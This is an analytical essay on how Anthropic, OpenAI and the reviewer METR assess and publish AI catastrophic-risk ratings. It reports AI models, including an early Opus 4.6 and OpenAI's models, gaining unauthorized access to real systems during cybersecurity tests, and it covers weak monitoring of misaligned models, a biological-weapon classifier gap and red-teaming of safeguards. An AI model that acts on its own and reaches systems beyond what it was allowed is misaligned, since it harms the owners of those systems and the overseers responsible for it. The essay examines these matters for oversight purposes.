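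Labels of this kind are most useful for comparison. "Higher than for previous models" indicated that the risk was rising, and Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Readers could check that statement against the next report, unlike "very low" alone.

### From ratings to a cost-benefit verdict

At the end of the February report's summary, having found the risks low, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it cited was remaining in a position to put AI to especially beneficial uses, make safety practices practical, and inform the world about AI.

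This verdict is the closest thing in the report to a public acceptance of risk, but the ratings don't give enough information to support it. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, a probability of 1 in 10,000 means an expected 100,000 deaths, and a probability of 1 in a million means 1,000. An executive could call both probabilities "very low", but benefits large enough to justify the second might fall far short of justifying the first. The benefits and the deaths also aren't measured in the same units, so nobody can tell how much higher the ratings would have to be before the benefits no longer justified the risk.

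The answer also depends on what would happen without Anthropic. If other developers would have done the same safety research a year later, the benefit is a year's head start, but it is much larger if nobody would have done it. Anthropic and its critics are also divided over a pause because they disagree about what rivals would do. Here too, the company is judging the social value of activities it profits from.

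The verdict applies to development and deployment "to date", so it approves decisions the company had already made: Opus 4.6 was on sale and in heavy internal use when the report came out. A cost-benefit test can influence a launch only if someone applies it beforehand and the result could count against launching. Anthropic said that future reports would also review key decisions made since the previous report. This would help outsiders trace any effect on those decisions, but only after they were made.

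### Eleven months without the biological filters

When Anthropic published the February ratings, one of its main safeguards against biological weapons had been off for part of its traffic for nine months, and the report did not account for this.

The safeguard is a set of classifiers, small AI systems that read a conversation and block it if the model is about to help with a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not cover any conversations on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and grade their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the August report. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

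Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic says many of them could not have screened out even the less capable of the two kinds of attacker it plans for. It writes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

The cause was a software setting intended for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the people who reviewed suspicious conversations received none from these platforms. They would also have received none if nobody had been misusing the systems, so the lack of alerts could not by itself reveal the fault.

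Anthropic then searched the old transcripts. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human message from the affected period and flag harmful biological content:

| Transcripts flagged as high-risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| From contractors hired to try to make the model misbehave | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
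| From other contractors | 62 | All |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and a person would need sustained help over weeks to get far with a weapon.

This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened. Its weakest point is the middle row. Anthropic itself names red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave, as the job an attacker would have wanted, because dangerous questions are normal there. Yet staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. Even if all 30 were innocent, up to about 35 of the 378 could statistically be something else. Reading the remaining 348 would take a small team a few days and would settle the matter better than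 further argument about probabilities.

How much the gap raised the risk depends on how many attackers knew about it. Suppose the classifiers cut an attacker's chance of getting serious help from 20% to 1%. If one attacker in a hundred used a contractor platform, the average chance would rise only from 1% to about 1.2%. If half did, it would rise to 10.5%. Anthropic didn't know about the gap, so few attackers can have known about it, but any contractor could have discovered it by asking a forbidden question and getting an answer.

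Anthropic now assesses the risk from known kinds of weapon in February as low, not "very low". It acknowledges that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report's description of the classifiers may have been accurate for the traffic they covered, but its list of places where people could reach the models was incomplete, and more careful testing of the classifiers would not have revealed this. The case fits ISO's note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk.

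A reviewer who read the February argument closely would probably have missed the gap too, because the argument was internally consistent. Finding the gap required comparing the report with the running systems. Even independent reviewers share a company's blind spots if they work only from its own account.

Anthropic concludes from the episode that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Applying this conclusion to every rating, not just the one it corrected, would be consistent. A company that has found one serious flaw by April should raise its estimate of how many remain, including in defences against misaligned models, where a failure would be harder to see.

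The contractor platforms had a second failure. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and had used the models for unassigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. No one took model weights or customer data.

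Mowshowitz had been sceptical of periodic risk reports but changed his mind after reading about mistakes like these, because Anthropic did not have to disclose them. The disclosure counts in the company's favour, but it was slow. The gap closed in April, but Anthropic did not publicly correct the February rating until 14 August.

### Why the misalignment rating rose to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" because it had become less certain of its formal arguments, though it said they "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It cited recent incidents in which models, including its own, had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported one of these incidents ten days before the risk report came out, and Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts of that incident when it published.

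The Next Web reports that senior staff argued both for and against the change and that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company". This account comes from a review by Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The answer took 24 minutes and began with a statement of the model's conflict of interest.

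The model found the draft candid and largely faithful, with three faults:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data, on which the argument relied, had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into training.
- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published a general description.

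Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but said it had not had time to address the first two in more detail. It put the publication date ahead of a more accurate text, at least to that extent. The review is a weak guarantee, since a model that was hiding something would be unlikely to reveal it, but readers don't have to trust the model to rely on criticisms that the company accepts.

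Rating a risk higher than the argument supports can be sensible. If the argument leads to "very low" but surprises keep happening, it is probably missing something. But the rating then rests on a discussion that outsiders cannot inspect, and a company could use the same freedom to lower a rating. Mowshowitz agrees with "low" and adds that Anthropic's own argument already required it. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, for instance by someone who corrupts the training data, as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

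The February rating of the same threat also did not account for a relevant incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6, the February report's main subject, gained unauthorized access to a real system in January. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

These reports do not rate offensive hacking separately, because Anthropic's policy does not list it among the catastrophic threats. According to the cybersecurity commentary, hacking still led to more of the changes in the August report than anything else. The report had to treat evidence about hacking as evidence about a threat that the company does rate.

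### What METR made of the arguments

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. It published four reviews in 2026:

| Published | Threat | What METR worked from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Misalignment (Opus 4.6) | Unredacted report and other material | Agreed with the rating, but found some supporting claims weak |
| May | Automated research (February report) | The report and further non-public material | The report did not adequately support "very low" |
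| October | Misalignment (August report) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Best guess: the risk was low. Not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher one |
| November | Automated research (August report) | Internal version and extensive company data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

The March review concerned a separate document, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write such a report for every clearly more capable model. Anthropic says it did so because it was getting hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating research, and doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. This fits the forcing-function prediction that an uncomfortable result near a threshold leads to extra work, although the work here was an assessment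 and not a safeguard.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, with places where more analysis would help. Weak supporting claims matter less than they would in a proof, because a conclusion backed by several independent reasons can survive the loss of one. But the reasons in Anthropic's report depend on each other, since the test results are strong evidence only if the model could not have faked them.

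METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was harsher, and did not find Anthropic's conclusion about automated research adequately supported. Anthropic's February report had spent about five pages on the subject, a ninth of the space it gave misalignment, and its rating there was the most confident in the report. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff, which METR faulted for its small sample.

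Small surveys leave a lot of room for error. If 20 employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, up to about 14% of their colleagues might think that it could, even if the 20 were a random sample. The few employees who use the model most heavily would be the most likely to know, and a survey of 20 might include none of them. Employees' opinions are also a poor substitute for a test, though Anthropic had begun to run out of tests that its models did not pass.

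METR's finding means that readers in February had less reason to believe the "very low" rating for automated research than Anthropic's confident wording implied. METR did not say that the risk was high, and the rating may be correct even without good support.

By October the disagreement was now about safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

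If residual risk is low because the models cannot yet do much harm, then inherent risk was also low, and the safeguards have not had a serious test. The rating will then rise with each more capable model unless the safeguards improve as fast. Anthropic said in April that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low, but the October review gives little reason to be confident that it was on that path.

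In November METR assessed the risks from automated research again, this time with far more information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before the danger is high.

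Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at the point where AI doubles the overall rate of AI progress, a definition the company reworded between its February and August reports. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), METR's accompanying assessment found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The two statements use different starting points and describe different months, so they do not directly contradict each other. But they show that Anthropic was close to the threshold it said it had not crossed, and that the result depends heavily on how speed is measured.

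### What Anthropic changed in response

The reviews most clearly affected the documents themselves. After METR commented on the Opus 4.6 report of 11 February, Anthropic gave it a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed that version too, and expected the public text to follow. Much the same happened in May, when METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes. Anthropic had improved the section but had not met the main objection, and the updated review still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

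In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for automated research to "low". METR's criticism may have contributed, but by then Anthropic's clearest tests had stopped registering improvements in its models, which was reason enough to be less confident.

Some changes went beyond the text of the reports. According to the cybersecurity commentary, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The search for transcripts to give METR uncovered the January incident. These results came from testing a system and requesting raw records, which suggests that reviewers can achieve most through such work, rather than by reading a report and commenting on its argument.

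On 31 August, Anthropic announced wider changes, including broader monitoring inside the company, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It presented these changes as a response to the summer's incidents, so they are poor evidence that reviews or ratings influence its conduct.

All four reviews appeared after the models they covered were in use, so none could have changed the decision to deploy them. The October misalignment review described models as they stood on 15 July, 97 days earlier. A review that late can influence only the next model or the next report.

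### What reviewers may see and publish

The terms of METR's access have varied. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, and Anthropic asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. For the October 2026 review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes, which did not affect the conclusions.

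On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that six METR staff have company hardware, office space, and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR lists which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

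Better access seems to have made the published review harder to check. A reviewer who has seen how the company does its research may be unable to explain a conclusion without revealing something valuable to a rival, while one who has read only the company's report knows few secrets that would need to be removed. The public then has to take METR's word for conclusions it might otherwise have checked against the evidence. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous if careless developers had it. But a company would also want to keep such a method from competitors for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't separate the two motives.

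The full record behind the redacted August report is probably somewhat less comforting than the published one. METR thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing withheld examples, and Claude objected in its review to the removal of a particularly informative incident. Both reviewers had private access and thought the public was missing something important.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its reviews to provide much assurance. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. In the September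 essay that promised employee-like access, Amodei compared the idea to government supervisors sometimes working inside a bank, though a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

METR's verdicts are some evidence against the charge that it is anxious to please, since it told Anthropic in May that its conclusion lacked support and said the same after seeing the planned changes. They don't answer the structural complaint, which is about what would happen if METR found something that threatened a major launch. Nothing published so far has tested that. When a company can veto publication, as Anthropic could with the October review, the public sees only the reviews that the company allowed.

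Anthropic has created one way to get an outside review that management does not control. Since April, its policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not used this power when the August report appeared. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time.

### Whether other developers publish anything comparable

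The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI's documents on Astra include detailed test results and disclose a specific weakness in monitoring, but they accompany the launch of one model. Anthropic reports periodically on all its models, rates each threat and corrects its old reports. Other developers may have given regulators similar assessments, since the European Code and California's law both require confidential reports, but the public cannot compare those.

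The nearest public comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The exercise examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start running without their developers' permission. METR says that, apart from exceptions it marks, none of the companies removed information important to the report's conclusions. All four have therefore let an outsider examine a misalignment risk at least once, and readers can compare the results because one evaluator wrote them up.

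Without more reports of this kind, Anthropic's higher ratings could easily mislead readers. It is the only one of the four that has announced that a biological safeguard was off for eleven months, and it says it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps. A rival that has never checked for such gaps has none to announce, so its silence is equally compatible with better or worse safeguards.

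## What insiders say the statements changed in daily work

Risk reports contain little about ordinary meetings inside an AI company, such as whether people listen when someone cites the published policy. The most detailed account of such meetings comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy and published his personal view of the new version the day it came out, 24 February 2026. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its first policy and joined full-time in January 2025. He reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and teams across the company asked him what the policy required.

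That job let him see how the policy affected other people's work, though he would have heard more from teams that asked for advice than from teams that didn't. He also has a personal interest in his account, since he would like the kind of policy he helped invent to have worked, and the old version to have had faults that justified the rewrite he led. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

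### Filters that depended on many teams

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without the policy. He says the researchers who developed the classifiers chose that project largely because the policy created pressure for it. Anthropic also credits the policy with the classifiers, but it does so in the post announcing the policy rewrite that Karnofsky led, so this is not independent confirmation.

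Once the company had invented the classifiers, its engineers had to build them into its products, keep them fast and cheap to run, and adjust the products whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff handled customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decided who deserved an exemption. Partners that sell the models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers.

These people had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, some would have done their part and others would not, leaving the defences weak. To illustrate with invented percentages, if six groups each have an 80% chance of doing a necessary job, the chance that all six do it is about 26%. If a public goal raises each group's chance to 97%, the combined chance rises to about 83%. The Responsible Scaling Officer also met regularly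 with the departments and took part in decisions that could weaken the defences.

The coordination was less complete than Karnofsky knew, because the biological classifiers were still switched off on the contractors' platforms when he wrote. The office in charge of the policy had missed a group of users, though customers may have been much better protected than they would have been without the policy.

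Nick Joseph, an Anthropic co-founder who ran model training, described similar pressure in an interview recorded in May 2024. Someone from a safety team asked him roughly every week when the models would reach the next safety level. The safety teams had to be ready when the models gained a certain ability, with no fixed date to work to, and they worried that they would be late and hold up the company. Joseph was defending the policy in public and had a founder's financial stake in the company, but he spoke a year before Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards, so he could not have shaped his account to match their success.

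Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and saw the work from the engineering side, resigned two weeks before the rewrite. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints his letter to colleagues. Among his achievements he lists defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "actually putting those defences into production", but he does not say whether the policy was the reason for them. He also writes that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma was thinking of taking a poetry degree, so he had little career reason to flatter Anthropic, but he gives no example of the pressure, which makes his letter weak evidence for or against Karnofsky's account.

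### Having to explain a change

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a safeguards report to show its board and the public why it believed it met its new standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found writing it useful in itself. Staff had to collect information from many parts of the company, and having it in one place helped them see where the defences were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most.

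The report also affected later decisions. Karnofsky says that when staff considered giving a customer an exemption or changing how the classifiers worked, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He likes this because it discourages changes that raise risk but doesn't forbid any particular one.

Suppose a drug company asks Anthropic to turn off the biological filter for its researchers. A manager under pressure from the sales team might once have agreed in a short call. If Anthropic has to justify the exemption in print, the manager needs reasons that a sceptical outsider would accept. Those are easy to give if the researchers are vetted and the filter is blocking legitimate work, and hard to give if the only reason is the size of the contract.

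Karnofsky's account is the best insider evidence that publishing an assessment can influence decisions even when no limit forbids the change. He says he has seen many such decisions, but he doesn't say how many came out differently. The effect also depends on someone noticing a change that needs explaining. Nobody proposed to the policy office that contractors should go without filters, so its staff never had to defend the idea.

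### A security standard with two meanings

Karnofsky is less sure about the policy's effect on security. The standard Anthropic activated in 2025 led to a company-wide effort to protect model weights and made its security capacity grow faster. Much of the effort focused on limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives the company time to notice.

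Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorized access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders, and he believes the company probably met that version even without the limits on data.

He also worries that the focus on weights led the company to neglect duller improvements that would protect it against many kinds of attack. If so, the policy influenced the budget by directing money and attention to what it named, but it may have displaced work that would have reduced risk more.

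### Pressure to find that a model is not dangerous

The old policy said little about the levels above the one Anthropic reached in 2025, but staff generally understood that the company would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement did not apply soon, but they no longer felt the urgency of the earlier effort.

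If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of these higher thresholds, it might have had to pause on its own, which Karnofsky thought would badly hurt the company without helping the public much. He describes enormous pressure, which he felt himself, to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

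His account confirms the distortion prediction, and he was in a good position to see it. His assurance that the judgements stayed reasonable is harder to rely on, because small biases can add up unnoticed. If five people in turn each lower an estimate by 15%, which none of them would think unreasonable, the final figure is less than half of what it should have been.

Karnofsky expected the rewrite to make honesty easier, because a risk report no longer has to reach a particular conclusion for the company to avoid a pause. The evidence so far is mixed. METR found that the first full report did not adequately support its most confident rating. Anthropic raised several ratings in August, as Karnofsky would have predicted, but its models had also become more capable.

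OpenAI's handling of Astra is a partial counterexample. In July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, outside experts asked in Fortune (2026) why the company had not declared its "Critical" threshold crossed. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI's framework called for a halt in development after such a finding, and the company was preparing to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to reassure Wall Street and governments at the same time. So a company does not always avoid a finding that could hurt it. But OpenAI was able to release Astra two days after confirming the rating, a far smaller setback than the years-long pause Karnofsky feared. The Hugging Face attack had also made a denial hard to defend.

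Anthropic could instead have dealt with the pressure by keeping the penalty and letting someone else judge whether a model had crossed the line. Joseph said in 2024 that he would feel more comfortable with outside auditors, but that no established profession could yet do the job. Karnofsky gives related reasons for making outside review compulsory only for models with a very high level of ability. He argues that a reviewer chosen by the company would have great credibility, and that the company could not easily answer an unfair verdict without revealing secrets. Many suitable people also have social ties to Anthropic's staff, or work for nonprofits that its staff might fund. These difficulties are real, but they leave the judgement with the company that is under pressure.

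### Whether difficulty explains what worked

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and when meeting it would clearly reduce risk. His analogy is a runner who runs faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. An unreachable goal can lead staff to waste effort or slant their assessments.

He admits he helped make this mistake. The original goals came from asking what would make the risk low, and he had assumed companies would object to any they could not meet. For Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap, he and his colleagues asked who would have to do the work for each goal and whether those people thought they could do it.

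His rule rests on three cases at one company, and the goals differed in more than difficulty:

| Goal | Could staff reach it? | Was it clear? | Result, by Karnofsky's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons | Yes, as it turned out | Mostly | Stronger defences than the company would otherwise have had |
| Security standard activated in 2025 | Depended on the reading | No | More capacity, but doubtful priorities |
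| Safeguards for the higher levels | No, without something like a pause | No, mostly undefined | Little urgency, and pressure on assessments |

The clearest goal did best and the vaguest did worst, so clarity explains the pattern about as well as difficulty does. If clarity was the cause, Anthropic could have kept a demanding limit and defined it better. Karnofsky's rule is also easier to apply afterwards than in advance, since he did not know the jailbreak goal was achievable until the company had achieved it. A company that asks its staff what is doable will meet more of its goals, but possibly because it chose easier ones.

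Karnofsky and Joseph also give different explanations for why the policy worked. Joseph stressed that the company could not release a model and earn money from it without adequate safeguards, so the safety teams faced the same pressure as the product teams. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone knew that leadership had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. Under the new policy, he expects the pressure to come from public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews. He accepts that this threat is weaker than a halt in training, and says that staff have debated whether it will be enough.

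The jailbreak defences are poor evidence on this point because Anthropic built them while the old penalty was still in place. The roadmap is a better test. One of its goals is to develop a way of attacking Anthropic's own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty have found combined. If the company meets goals like this even when they compete with a launch for staff and computing power, Karnofsky's explanation will look much stronger.

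### OpenAI staff on tests that had to fit the launch

Former OpenAI staff mostly describe a gap between the company's risk statements and its decisions. In the spring of 2024, a few months after OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework, its leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o. The Decoder relays the accounts of three unnamed sources, who said members of the safety team felt pressed to rush the new tests for catastrophic risk to meet that date. One of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began.

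OpenAI staff fitted the tests into a single week. Many had expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought, according to the Sun Journal. The company replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team agreed that the work was compressed but said all the tests had been done. Both sides describe a fixed launch date and testing that had to fit it. A bad enough result might still have stopped the launch, but the testers were less likely to find one in so little time.

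A year later, testers outside the company made a similar complaint. They told reporters that they had been given six months to examine GPT-4 and had found concerning abilities only after two months. For the full version of o3, OpenAI reportedly gave them less than a week. One tester called this "reckless", according to TechBriefly (2025), while OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

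Also in the spring of 2025, a former OpenAI employee told a reporter that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalized that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was responsible. This is the most direct contradiction of Karnofsky's mechanism, because teams cannot use a public goal to coordinate if they do not know what it is. The employee was anonymous and may have worked far from the people who ran the tests, but according to Karnofsky, distant teams are the ones a public goal most needs to reach.

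Other former staff spoke under their own names:

| Witness | What they could see | Interest | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Three years on the technical staff, until February 2024 | Had resigned, and was publicly criticizing the company | Safety work was often rushed and not very solid |
| Rosie Campbell | A team preparing for advanced AI, from 2021 until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024 | Testified for Elon Musk, whose own AI company competes with OpenAI | A research organization came to focus on products |
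| Steven Adler | Past safety research, but by 2025 only the published framework | Had left the company | The 2025 update quietly dropped safety tests of fine-tuned models, but he was glad of an update overall |

Saunders testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee about his three years at the company (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Adler's comments in Fortune (2025) concern the wording of a commitment more than daily work.

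Campbell testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers called her, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Under cross-examination she accepted that OpenAI probably needed significant funding, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Her most specific example was that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, NeuronFeed reports. The release came before OpenAI published its first framework, so it shows how the company treated an internal check rather than a public limit. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether Campbell had described her workplace accurately.

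These accounts all describe OpenAI before the summer of 2026, when it held back large training runs and put new controls on its staff's use of Astra. They are good evidence that a company can publish a framework and still let the launch date set the schedule, but weaker evidence that OpenAI still works that way.

### Knowing the danger and carrying on

The permission prediction is that people who have admitted a risk feel freer to take it. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, comes closest to describing this. In a social media post announcing his resignation in September, he wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with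 our lives”*).

Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, replied in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks still works for the company he was describing, so he had more to lose by saying this than Coxon, who had already left and was urging others to demand different conditions.

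If admitting a danger were enough to make people cautious, Anthropic should have held back the most. But neither man says that publishing the danger made his colleagues relax. Both blame competition, which would push the companies forward even if they published nothing. Neither describes safety work that stopped because a report had already disclosed the problem, which would be evidence for the permission effect.

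Karnofsky hopes that rivals will feel pressure to match Anthropic's reports. Shaya Zarkesh, another former colleague, doubts it. In a letter reported by EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he argues that Anthropic has alienated the companies it wants to lead by example. He says that conversations after he left Anthropic changed his view of OpenAI, so this is partly an outsider's judgement.

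### Staff pressure as a rival explanation

Companies may also add safeguards because researchers they badly need to keep demand them. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that some researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and considerable freedom to speak in public, and that they have used that position to push executives towards stronger safety measures.

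In July, staff at several companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. It had more than 1,100 signatures according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and more than 1,300 according to Nolan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). People who thought their employers' published limits were sufficient would have had less reason to ask for outside restraint.

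Researchers like these might have obtained the jailbreak defences without any policy, which would make Karnofsky's best example much weaker. But a published goal can give staff more influence, because an engineer who objects to a shortcut can quote the company's own promise. Karnofsky says that such policies depend on people inside the company who take them seriously. If he is right, another company could copy Anthropic's text word for word and see little change.

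Ordinary employees have less leverage. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's channels for raising concerns. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them. The appeal's organizers chose quotations that support their campaign, so these interviews can't show how common such fears are. But an employee who has them may not report that a launch breaks a limit.

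AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who speak up, has designed an anonymous survey open to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The questions cover what discourages people from raising concerns and how their companies handle them. The survey could give a broader picture, and including Google DeepMind is useful because the detailed accounts so far come from Anthropic and OpenAI. But AIWI says it will not compare companies, so the results would not show whether staff find it easier to object at companies with detailed risk reports than at those without them.

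## Decisions to delay, restrict, proceed or rewrite the limit

Recorded decisions can be used to check what insiders remember. Because they are dated, anyone can compare them with what the company had published beforehand. The comparison is most useful when the company had already stated a limit and keeping to it required a significant sacrifice.

### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required them once a model could significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the protections because it could no longer rule out the possibility.

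Anthropic had described these safeguards in a non-binding plan published in October 2024. The plan had four layers of defence against misuse: control over who could use a version with adjusted safeguards, classifiers that filtered conversations as they happened, slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks. It also listed security measures, including requiring more than one person to authorize access to the model's weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Seven months later Anthropic launched a model under the standard. This sequence fits Karnofsky's account, in which a declared goal led many teams to build something they might otherwise have left unfinished.

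A less flattering change came on 14 May, eight days before the launch, when Anthropic amended a footnote to its policy. The security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may only have settled an argument among staff about whether the standard covered a skilled employee with access to the weights. But Anthropic adopted the reading that was easier to satisfy, just before it had to meet the standard.

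The decision required engineering work and computing power for the classifiers, which annoyed some customers by blocking harmless requests. Besides the policy, the best explanation for the decision is fear of the consequences. A company that sold an unfiltered model while suspecting it could help a terrorist would risk ruin after an attack, so Anthropic would probably have built some kind of filter even without a policy. The policy better explains why Anthropic acted on a suspicion, and why the filters were ready when it did.

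### OpenAI's similar decision on Astra

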